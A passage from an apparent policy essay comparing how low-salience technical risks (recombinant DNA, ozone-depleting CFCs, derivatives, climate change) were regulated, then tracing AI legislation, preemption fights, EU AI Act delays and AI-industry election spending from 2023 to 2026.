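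Challengers can win without persuading the whole public if they take their case to a more sympathetic institution. Cairney describes this as a separate strategy from widening the audience. Widening the audience requires broad, simple language because technical detail puts most people off. A judge or a specialised committee can follow a technical argument, so a group that goes to court need not simplify its case as much. Opponents of nuclear power used both strategies, and their early gains came from finding more sympathetic institutions.

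### Why famous cases mislead

All four risks are well known because they became prominent, so studying only them can be misleading. Suppose that a country has 100 corporate scandals and five lead to a major law. Somebody had a bill ready in all five cases, but also in 60 of the other 95. A historian who studied only the five successes might conclude that preparation leads to reform, yet only 5 of the 65 scandals with a bill ready, or about 8%, led to a major law. Having a bill ready would still be worthwhile, because no scandal without one led to a major law.

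A better method starts with the events and then looks for their consequences. Birkland does this in *After Disaster* for earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and his cases include failures as well as successes. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), he finds that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their policy field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilise, often to widen or contain the issue. The effect depends on the event and on who is already organised in the field.

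Oil spills show how much it can matter that organised groups are ready before an accident. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups were prepared, and Congress had been arguing about liability for spills since the 1970s. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Hurricanes destroy far more homes, but few groups campaign against them and no company is responsible for them. Attention tends to go to rescue and rebuilding. Nuclear power had organised groups on both sides well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so each side had its own interpretation ready.

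Unlike most AI failures, the disasters Birkland studied visibly damaged particular places. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice could do more harm than a small oil spill without producing any photographs. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later encyclopedia article, stresses that focusing events have different effects at different times and in different fields, so Birkland's results cannot be used to estimate how often AI failures would put an issue on the political agenda.

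*Billionaire Backlash* covers failures as well as successes, but it doesn't show how often scandals lead to reform. Lee told Grossmann that the average effect of all scandals on policy might be small and might not be very positive. He and Culpepper set out to learn how reform becomes possible in the exceptional cases. Those cases are useful to a campaigner deciding what to prepare, but deciding whether to wait for a scandal would require knowing how many others led to no reform.

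## Technical risks decided without lasting mass attention

Most technical risks never hold the public's attention for long. Specialists, companies and a few officials decide what to do about them while voters ignore the issue or soon lose interest. Genetic engineering, the ozone layer, financial derivatives and climate change all reached the front pages, but mass attention never lasted until governments had made the main decisions. The results ranged from a treaty that is repairing the ozone layer to a financial exemption that Congress reversed after a crash.

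### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, about an experiment Berg was planning with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack feared that the virus's genes might end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues, and in 1974 he and other biologists asked laboratories worldwide to pause some recombinant DNA experiments until someone had assessed the risks.

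About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructs the meeting from its records. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until it ended. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists about liability and predicted that government would insist on a say. This made the scientists more eager to show that they could settle the matter themselves. The next day they agreed that work should restart under safeguards, with only four or five voting against.

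A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the agreement a day later as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Fuller guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of laboratory security, from P1 for harmless organisms to P4, which required airlocks and protective clothing. They also relied on weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive in people.

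According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers paid little attention to genetic engineering before the Asilomar conference, then ran scare headlines. Yet in a late-1980s survey described in Agres's *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*, 39% of Americans had still never heard of genetic engineering, and 80% either had not heard of it or felt too poorly informed to comment on its regulation. The attentive public consisted largely of biologists, their critics in other university departments, and people who lived near their laboratories.

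Those neighbours mattered most in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. Biologists who thought it unsafe were making little headway inside the university, and some of them invited a city councillor to watch the debate. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that a local newspaper ran a cover story on the dispute in June 1976. One of the mayor's secretaries noticed it, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, called public hearings. The case is a good test of Schattschneider's theory because we can tell which side was losing before the conflict grew.

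The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an account by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that took part. It also appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board accepted the NIH guidelines and recommended going beyond them with health monitoring for laboratory workers and other limits, but it did not recommend banning the whole technique. The city made these rules law in 1977 and prohibited P4 research altogether.

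Congress came close to regulating recombinant DNA research much more strictly. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill to create a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Members introduced at least a dozen bills between 1976 and 1979, but none became law. Scientists lobbied hard against the strictest versions, including some who had first raised the alarm but changed their minds after seeing later evidence. Harvard wanted a federal law that would override local ones, and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that a House committee chairman asked the university's lobbyist to draft one. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) attributes the failure partly to animosity between that chairman and the head of the subcommittee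 shaping the bill. Few voters were following the bill, so neither man risked much by letting it fail.

The biologists largely won. NIH kept control of the rules and began relaxing them in January 1979, after the experiments had caused no harm. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

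It is hard to tell whether the guidelines made anyone safer. No new epidemic has come from this research, but that would also be true if the danger had been negligible. Fredrickson argues against judging Asilomar by the absence of disasters, because the scientists could not have foreseen it in 1975. Given what they knew, losing two or three years was a small sacrifice to guard against an unknown hazard.

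Companies that took no federal money could ignore the NIH rules, a serious gap that local rules partly filled. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory even though the city's rules were stricter than its neighbours'. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and according to an internal document, "the battle […] has been fought" in Cambridge, while nearby towns were unpredictable. The city turned out to have accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped to write a new one. The company accepted inspections and fees but refused to reapply for its permit every year.

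By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had rules of their own, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research. Scheffler thinks the rules helped by protecting investors from sudden changes in local opinion. But the Californian companies Genentech and Cetus looked for towns that would leave them alone, so firms do not always prefer clear rules to none.

### The ozone layer

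Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the propellant in most spray cans and the coolant in most refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that press coverage led Americans to cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half in less than three years. He suggests they responded because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray deodorant is no great hardship.

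Other figures suggest a slightly smaller change. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), a US Environmental Protection Agency press release, CFCs released from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, or 41%. Some of that fall came from manufacturers switching to other propellants, so it reflects their fear of losing customers as well as customers' own choices. Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosols, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs.

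This mass attention worked on the part of the problem that people could see. The government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, when many producers had already given them up. It did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. The EPA expected to decide the following year whether to control those uses, but the country had no such controls until 1988. After Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980, officials were sceptical of new limits, and little happened on ozone until 1983.

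In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. This "ozone hole" caught the public's attention, but the debate over an international treaty then took place mostly among atmospheric scientists, diplomats, White House economists and chemical companies. In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan for strong action. His administration remained divided until its economists compared costs with benefits.

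The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion. These estimates depend on projections to 2165 and on how heavily economists discount the distant future, but both benefit figures would exceed the cost even if the EPA had overstated them fiftyfold.

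The industry changed sides too. DuPont, the largest producer, had told a Senate panel in the 1970s that the theory was speculative, but in 1986 it supported an international freeze. By then CFCs were not very profitable, and the company was making progress on replacements. According to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), the few firms that made CFCs also had substitutes ready or in development. A treaty would stop foreign rivals from selling CFCs while DuPont sold substitutes.

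The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its members to halve CFC production by 1998. Poorer countries got ten extra years, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Europeans had shown little interest in ozone, and their governments, especially Britain's, had protected their own CFC producers. Those governments still signed, after bargaining the Americans down from a 95% cut, so the treaty evidently did not require mass public interest in every country.

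A decade earlier, American consumers had nonetheless helped make this settlement possible by shrinking the aerosol market, which left American producers with less to lose from further limits and more reason to invent alternatives. Those incentives remained at the time of the treaty, even though consumers' attention had faded.

The Montreal Protocol reduced the risk and lasted. Governments tightened it several times. Singer (2023), in *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States*, says the ozone layer could recover by the middle of this century. In the 1980s, the EPA projected that half of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100 without controls.

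### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Traders buy and sell some derivatives on public exchanges. They arrange others, called over-the-counter derivatives, privately, usually with a large bank. In the 1990s no regulator could see the whole over-the-counter market. The attentive public consisted of a few dozen officials and legislators, the banks that dealt in these contracts, and their lawyers.

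In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small federal agency led by Brooksley Born, asked for comment on whether the over-the-counter derivatives market needed rules on disclosure, record-keeping and reserves, without proposing any. The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan, and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Arthur Levitt, publicly objected the same day. They argued that even asking these questions might cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts worth trillions of dollars. Their allies in the industry added that trading would move to London.

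Four months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded fourteen banks and brokerages to put $3.6 billion into the fund. On Kingdon's theory this was a policy window, but Born had only a list of questions and no drafted rule. Congress then barred her agency from issuing new rules for about six months. The rescue had worked, no ordinary savers had visibly lost money, and Born had no public following to call on. She left office in 1999.

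In December 2000 Congress exempted most over-the-counter derivatives from regulation by attaching the Commodity Futures Modernization Act to a spending bill thousands of pages long. The method fits Arnold's account, since a legislator who voted for the package could say it was a vote to keep the government open. But leaders had little need to hide the act, because an earlier version had passed the House by 377 votes to 4.

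The banks had won completely, and the market's face value grew from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. The money at risk was much less, closer to $20 trillion, but the danger came from who held that risk. The insurer AIG had sold protection against default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt without setting aside enough to pay. When the housing market fell, its customers demanded cash it did not have, and the government eventually committed up to $182 billion to save it.

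A majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the exemption was a key turning point on the way to the crisis. Its four Republican appointees disagreed, and the exemption certainly did not cause the bad mortgages. Born's questions might have led only to weak rules. But a requirement to hold reserves against each contract, which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later introduced, would have made AIG's position much harder to build. The quiet settlement therefore failed to reduce the risk and lasted less than ten years.

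### Climate change

Climate scientists had mostly agreed by the end of the 1970s that the world would warm, but few other people were paying attention. In a 1986 poll that the National Academies cite, only two in five Americans had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. After interviewers explained it, 24% called it a very serious problem, twice the share in 1982. As with AI now, people expressed concern when asked but did not treat the issue as a priority.

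Global warming reached a mass audience during the hot summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that it had begun. Press coverage peaked that year, declined in the early 1990s and returned in late 1997, according to studies reviewed by Corbett (2004). One of those studies attributed the decline to the lack of a dramatic crisis. According to a history on the American Institute of Physics website, corporations and conservative groups meanwhile spent heavily to spread doubt, and American media did not clearly report until about 2005 that scientists had settled the main question.

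International climate talks followed the ozone model, but the interests involved were different. Countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' emissions, in December 1997. Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any such treaty if it exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Sunstein attributes the contrast with the Montreal Protocol to cost. Prominent analyses at the time found that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than the country would gain. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, objected that the comparison understates the differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable guide. Either way, fossil fuels powered most of the economy and had no cheap replacement, and oil companies, unlike DuPont, had no new product waiting.

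The United States passed a large climate law in August 2022, when inflation was voters' chief worry and climate change was far down their lists. Its sponsors called it the Inflation Reduction Act. It offered about $370 billion in tax credits and other support for clean energy. Several modelling groups expected American emissions to fall by about 40% from 2005 to 2030 with the law and about 30% without it. Congress passed it on strict party-line votes, with the vice-president breaking a tie in the Senate.

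An issue public within the Democratic Party explains the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 better than mass attention or industry expertise does. Activists, donors and primary voters had spent years making action on climate change a condition of their support. It also helped that solar power had become roughly 90% cheaper over the 2010s. The last obstacle was one Democratic senator, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who settled the terms in private with the party's Senate leader.

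When one party passes a law alone, the next government can undo it. In July 2025 a Republican Congress voted to end the 2022 law's tax credits for electric cars that September and to close its wind and solar credits to most later projects, but it kept much of the support for nuclear power and batteries. Companies had built many of the new factories in Republican districts, and 21 House Republicans had asked their leaders in March to protect the credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the 2025 law. That law also contained large tax cuts, so few voters could have traced a lost factory to the vote, and few considered climate important enough to look. The plants already built remain, so the 2022 law is still a partial success, though a shrinking one.

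### When quiet policymaking protected people

| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Derivatives | Climate change (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who followed it closely | Biologists, their critics, laboratory neighbours | Atmospheric scientists, officials, chemical firms | Banks, financial regulators | Scientists, energy firms, Democratic activists |
| Who won | Biologists, with local concessions | Supporters of controls | Banks | Fossil fuel firms for decades, then each party in turn |
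| Expert agreement | Grew as experiments proved harmless | Strong by 1986–88 | Senior officials agreed, and were wrong | Strong on the cause, weak on the cost of action |
| Cheap alternative | Weakened bacteria, safer laboratories | New propellants and coolants | Exchange trading, which cut banks' profits | None until the 2010s |
| What companies wanted | Predictable permits | Limits that also bound their rivals | A guarantee of no regulation | Mostly no limits |
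| Did the outcome last? | Yes, in relaxed form | Yes, and governments tightened it | Ten years | Partly |

Expert agreement protected people only when the experts had evidence that could prove them wrong. Biologists learned something from every harmless experiment, and instruments could measure ozone over Antarctica regardless of what DuPont wanted. Financial officials took years of profitable trading as evidence of safety, although selling insurance against a crash looks safe until a crash happens. They also relied on the banks for much of what they knew, and because they shared that source, their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

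Cheap substitutes are probably the main reason ozone depletion was easier to address than climate change. Scientists reached firm conclusions about both problems, and both crossed borders, but replacing CFCs required relatively small changes by a few firms. Low cost also protects a policy after attention fades, because nobody has much to gain from repealing it. Price cannot be the whole explanation, however, since Congress cut support for solar power in 2025 even though it was already cheap.

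Industry's wish for common rules is the least dependable of the three conditions. Biogen wanted rules that would reassure its neighbours, DuPont wanted limits on its competitors, and the public gained in both cases. The banks also wanted a common rule, but theirs guaranteed that nobody would regulate them. An official should ask what a company's preferred rule would require beyond what the company already does.

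Quiet policymaking also seems to work better when the specialists know they could lose control of it if the issue drew wider political attention. Biologists at Asilomar hurried to agree because lawyers had warned them of the consequences of failing to, and NIH defended its guidelines while Kennedy's bills were pending. American chemical firms had already lost customers once. The derivatives dealers faced a threat only from Born's agency, and Congress removed it at their request.

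Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, especially since all of the conditions were present in the ozone case. The cases are also better known than most, so they leave out risks that were forgotten because officials handled them well, and risks that turned out not to be real.

The comparison suggests that specialists may be able to settle the rules for an AI danger without much public attention if researchers outside the companies can measure it themselves, as they could with CFCs. If only the developer can examine the system, officials are closer to the position of the regulators who trusted the banks in 1998.

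## AI laws and elections shaped by organised groups, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, legislators in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have argued over rules for AI systems that few people outside the developers can examine. Companies, trade associations, state officials, artists, child-safety groups and AI safety organisations did nearly all the lobbying. Voters took part mostly by answering polls, which each side quoted. The companies weakened or delayed most of the rules they disliked, but they repeatedly failed to persuade Congress to override state AI laws.

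### California's vetoed bill and its successor

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

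Three campaign groups sponsored the bill, including the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than a hundred employees of AI companies and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Organisations on the two sides supplied most of the testimony. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. In August, a committee dropped a planned state agency for advanced AI, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

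Polls from that summer conflicted. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that support for the bill among Californians rose from 59% in July to 70% in late August. The Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against, after telling respondents that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. Many respondents probably had no view of the bill until a pollster described it to them, as Converse's work would lead us to expect.

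The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. California's legislature has not overridden a veto since about 1980, so his decision was effectively final. Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, and few voters were likely to punish Newsom for siding with them.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it singled out models by size and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so his objection to size probably did not decide the veto. The two bills differed much more in what they required of companies.

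After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and Wiener wrote these ideas into SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final votes.

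### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former software engineer, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which passed the Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22 in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Supporters cited a poll showing more than 80% of New Yorkers in favour.

The most important changes came after these votes. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year, and they negotiate the amendments in private. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for months, and she proposed replacing most of the bill with California's wording. When she signed it in December 2025, the sponsors had kept a short deadline for reporting incidents and gained a state office to oversee developers, but had lost the ban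 on risky releases.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
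| Highest fine | 10% of training computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Broad support may have helped these bills pass the legislatures, where the votes were lopsided, but it did little to protect their contents. Polls can show that most people want AI companies to be careful, but pollsters seldom ask whether a first fine should be $10 million or $1 million, and a governor who chose the lower figure had little reason to fear that anyone would notice. Neither fine is large for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the duty to publish information probably matters more than the penalty.

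### The attempt to ban state AI laws

The companies' main aim in Washington was preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. On 8 May 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Altman said that following fifty different sets of rules would be a serious burden. Days later, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill more than a thousand pages long.

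The House passed the package by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said she had not known about the AI ban and would have voted against the bill because of it. This fits Arnold's account of how leaders make votes hard to trace. But members who have not agreed to a provision may turn against it once someone points it out.

Opponents of the ban had very different reasons. Forty attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers. Child-safety groups feared losing laws on chatbots and AI-made sexual images. Musicians wanted to protect a Tennessee law against cloning their voices. The country singer Martina McBride testified on voice cloning before a Senate subcommittee led by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. AI safety organisations wanted to save bills such as RAISE. In a YouGov poll for the Institute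 for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, voters opposed the ban by about three to one.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, first tied the ban to money for broadband. He then agreed with Blackburn to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children and artists. Campaigners objected that the exemptions were too narrow, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On 1 July 2025 the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

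The margin greatly overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted against the ban, four Republican defections were enough to defeat it. Once four had defected, the rest could gain nothing by voting for an unpopular measure that was going to fail. Public opinion probably had the most influence at this last stage, because it made voting for removal safe. The decisive step was Blackburn's withdrawal, and the groups that influenced her were organised and had a base in her state.

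The companies and their allies soon tried again. In November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, another long measure that Congress usually passes, but the final version left it out. In December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order was weaker than the ban on enforcement that Congress had refused to pass, because it could not repeal a state law.

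In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would, in return, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

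The proposed ban thus shrank from ten years with no federal rules, to five years with exemptions, to three years with audits. These concessions suggest that the 2025 defeat strengthened the bargaining position of preemption's opponents, though none of the later drafts satisfied them. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick route to a law. In September, the White House settled for voluntary commitments from companies.

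### The EU AI Act and its delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft put most of its duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and companies tried early to keep their general-purpose models out of that category. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

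After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models to its draft of the AI Act. In November 2023, about three weeks before negotiators reached a deal, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. The French startup Mistral and the German startup Aleph Alpha had lobbied their governments. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. Rights groups, creators' organisations and many AI researchers lobbied for binding rules.

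The final law contains binding duties for all general models and stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The three governments lost on that point but gained a code of practice as the usual way for companies to show that they comply. About a thousand participants helped draft the code under independent academics, and the large developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

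Standards bodies offer a more direct test of Culpepper's prediction that companies will dominate the committees that write technical rules. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half the members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act worked for companies or consultancies. The group has an interest in such findings, but others can check its count against the committee's membership.

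The committee's lateness then became a reason for delaying the law. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but that November it proposed moving the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. More than a hundred civil society groups objected to the wider package. In March 2026 the Parliament and the national governments both backed the later dates.

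In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% of Europeans said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. That majority did not stop the EU from postponing its rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months, and nobody had asked the public about the postponement. Companies had a reasonable argument for the delay, because a firm cannot easily comply with a law whose technical standards do not exist. European officials' worries about competing with the United States and China also contributed, so lobbying was one of several causes.

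### Election money

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, the super PAC Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing. Super PACs are American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. A rival network, Public First, followed some months later and calls for stronger safeguards.

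| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known funding | $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $40 million from Anthropic to the network's non-profit, Public First Action |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

The table's figures come from Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Public First Action, a non-profit, passed about $24 million to its super PACs. Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections. Such non-profits do not have to name their donors, so voters cannot tell whose money paid for the advertisements.

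*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI groups of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026. About $50 million of it helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that both sides also spent on state elections. These contests matter because state legislatures write the rules that Leading the Future wants to override.

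Bores became its best-known target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him before the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, while Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies about $13 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman.

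Bores's allies outspent his attackers, so the result does not prove that AI money can defeat a legislator who regulates AI. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry exchanged one likely supporter of regulation for another. The attacks made Bores nationally known, and nobody can say how he would have done if neither network had spent anything.

Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also ran advertisements that supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Leading the Future attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for immigration enforcement, even though a Palantir co-founder was one of the group's donors.

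Leaving AI out of the advertisements makes sense if few people vote on AI. An advertisement works better when it uses a subject that voters already care about, and Leading the Future also had reason to avoid AI because most Americans think it is moving too fast. The spending therefore did little to draw public attention to AI policy. Advertising on more prominent issues was a way to influence who would later write the low-salience rules on AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a second purpose, which is to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. Legislators can understand that threat even if voters never hear of it.

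After New York, the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race, between $4.1 million and $4.8 million depending on the count, supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

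| Race (November 2026) | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
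| North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules, against Laurie Buckhout (R) | Buckhout lost |

These results follow party lines more closely than positions on AI. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports most of them. Democrats took both the House and the Senate (Gil, 2026, *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*), and groups on either side of the AI dispute that backed Republicans in close races usually lost. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours AI regulation, spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Both senators lost, but so did many Republicans the group had not targeted.

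Win rates are an even worse guide. Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that claimed success in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%), where money might have mattered. White argues that such groups get much of their influence from legislators' fear of them, and that visible defeats reduce that fear. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

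Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to threaten several primary candidates in 2028. The best evidence on whether the group deters legislators would come from their behaviour between elections. Researchers could compare how many AI bills state legislators introduced before and after the attacks on Bores, separating those who plan to run for Congress from those who do not.

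### Why blocking was easier than building

AI's low salience throughout this period should have favoured the companies, yet they won some fights and lost others. Salience alone therefore cannot explain the outcomes, and it is more useful to look at which side needed a new law.

| Decision | Side that needed a new law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety groups | Weakened, then vetoed |
| SB 53 | Safety groups | Passed without audits |
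| RAISE Act | Safety groups | Passed, then rewritten |
| Federal ban on state laws, July 2025 | Companies | Defeated |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Companies | Left out |
| Delay to the EU AI Act | Companies | Backed by Parliament and governments |

In the American cases, the side that needed a new law either failed or had to give up much of what it wanted. A federal bill has to get through committees and floor votes in both chambers, a final agreement between them and the president's signature. If it had a 70% chance at each of six steps, and the steps were independent, its chance of becoming law would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The true odds are better than that, because a bill that wins easily in one committee tends to do well later, but opponents still have the advantage because they need to win only once.

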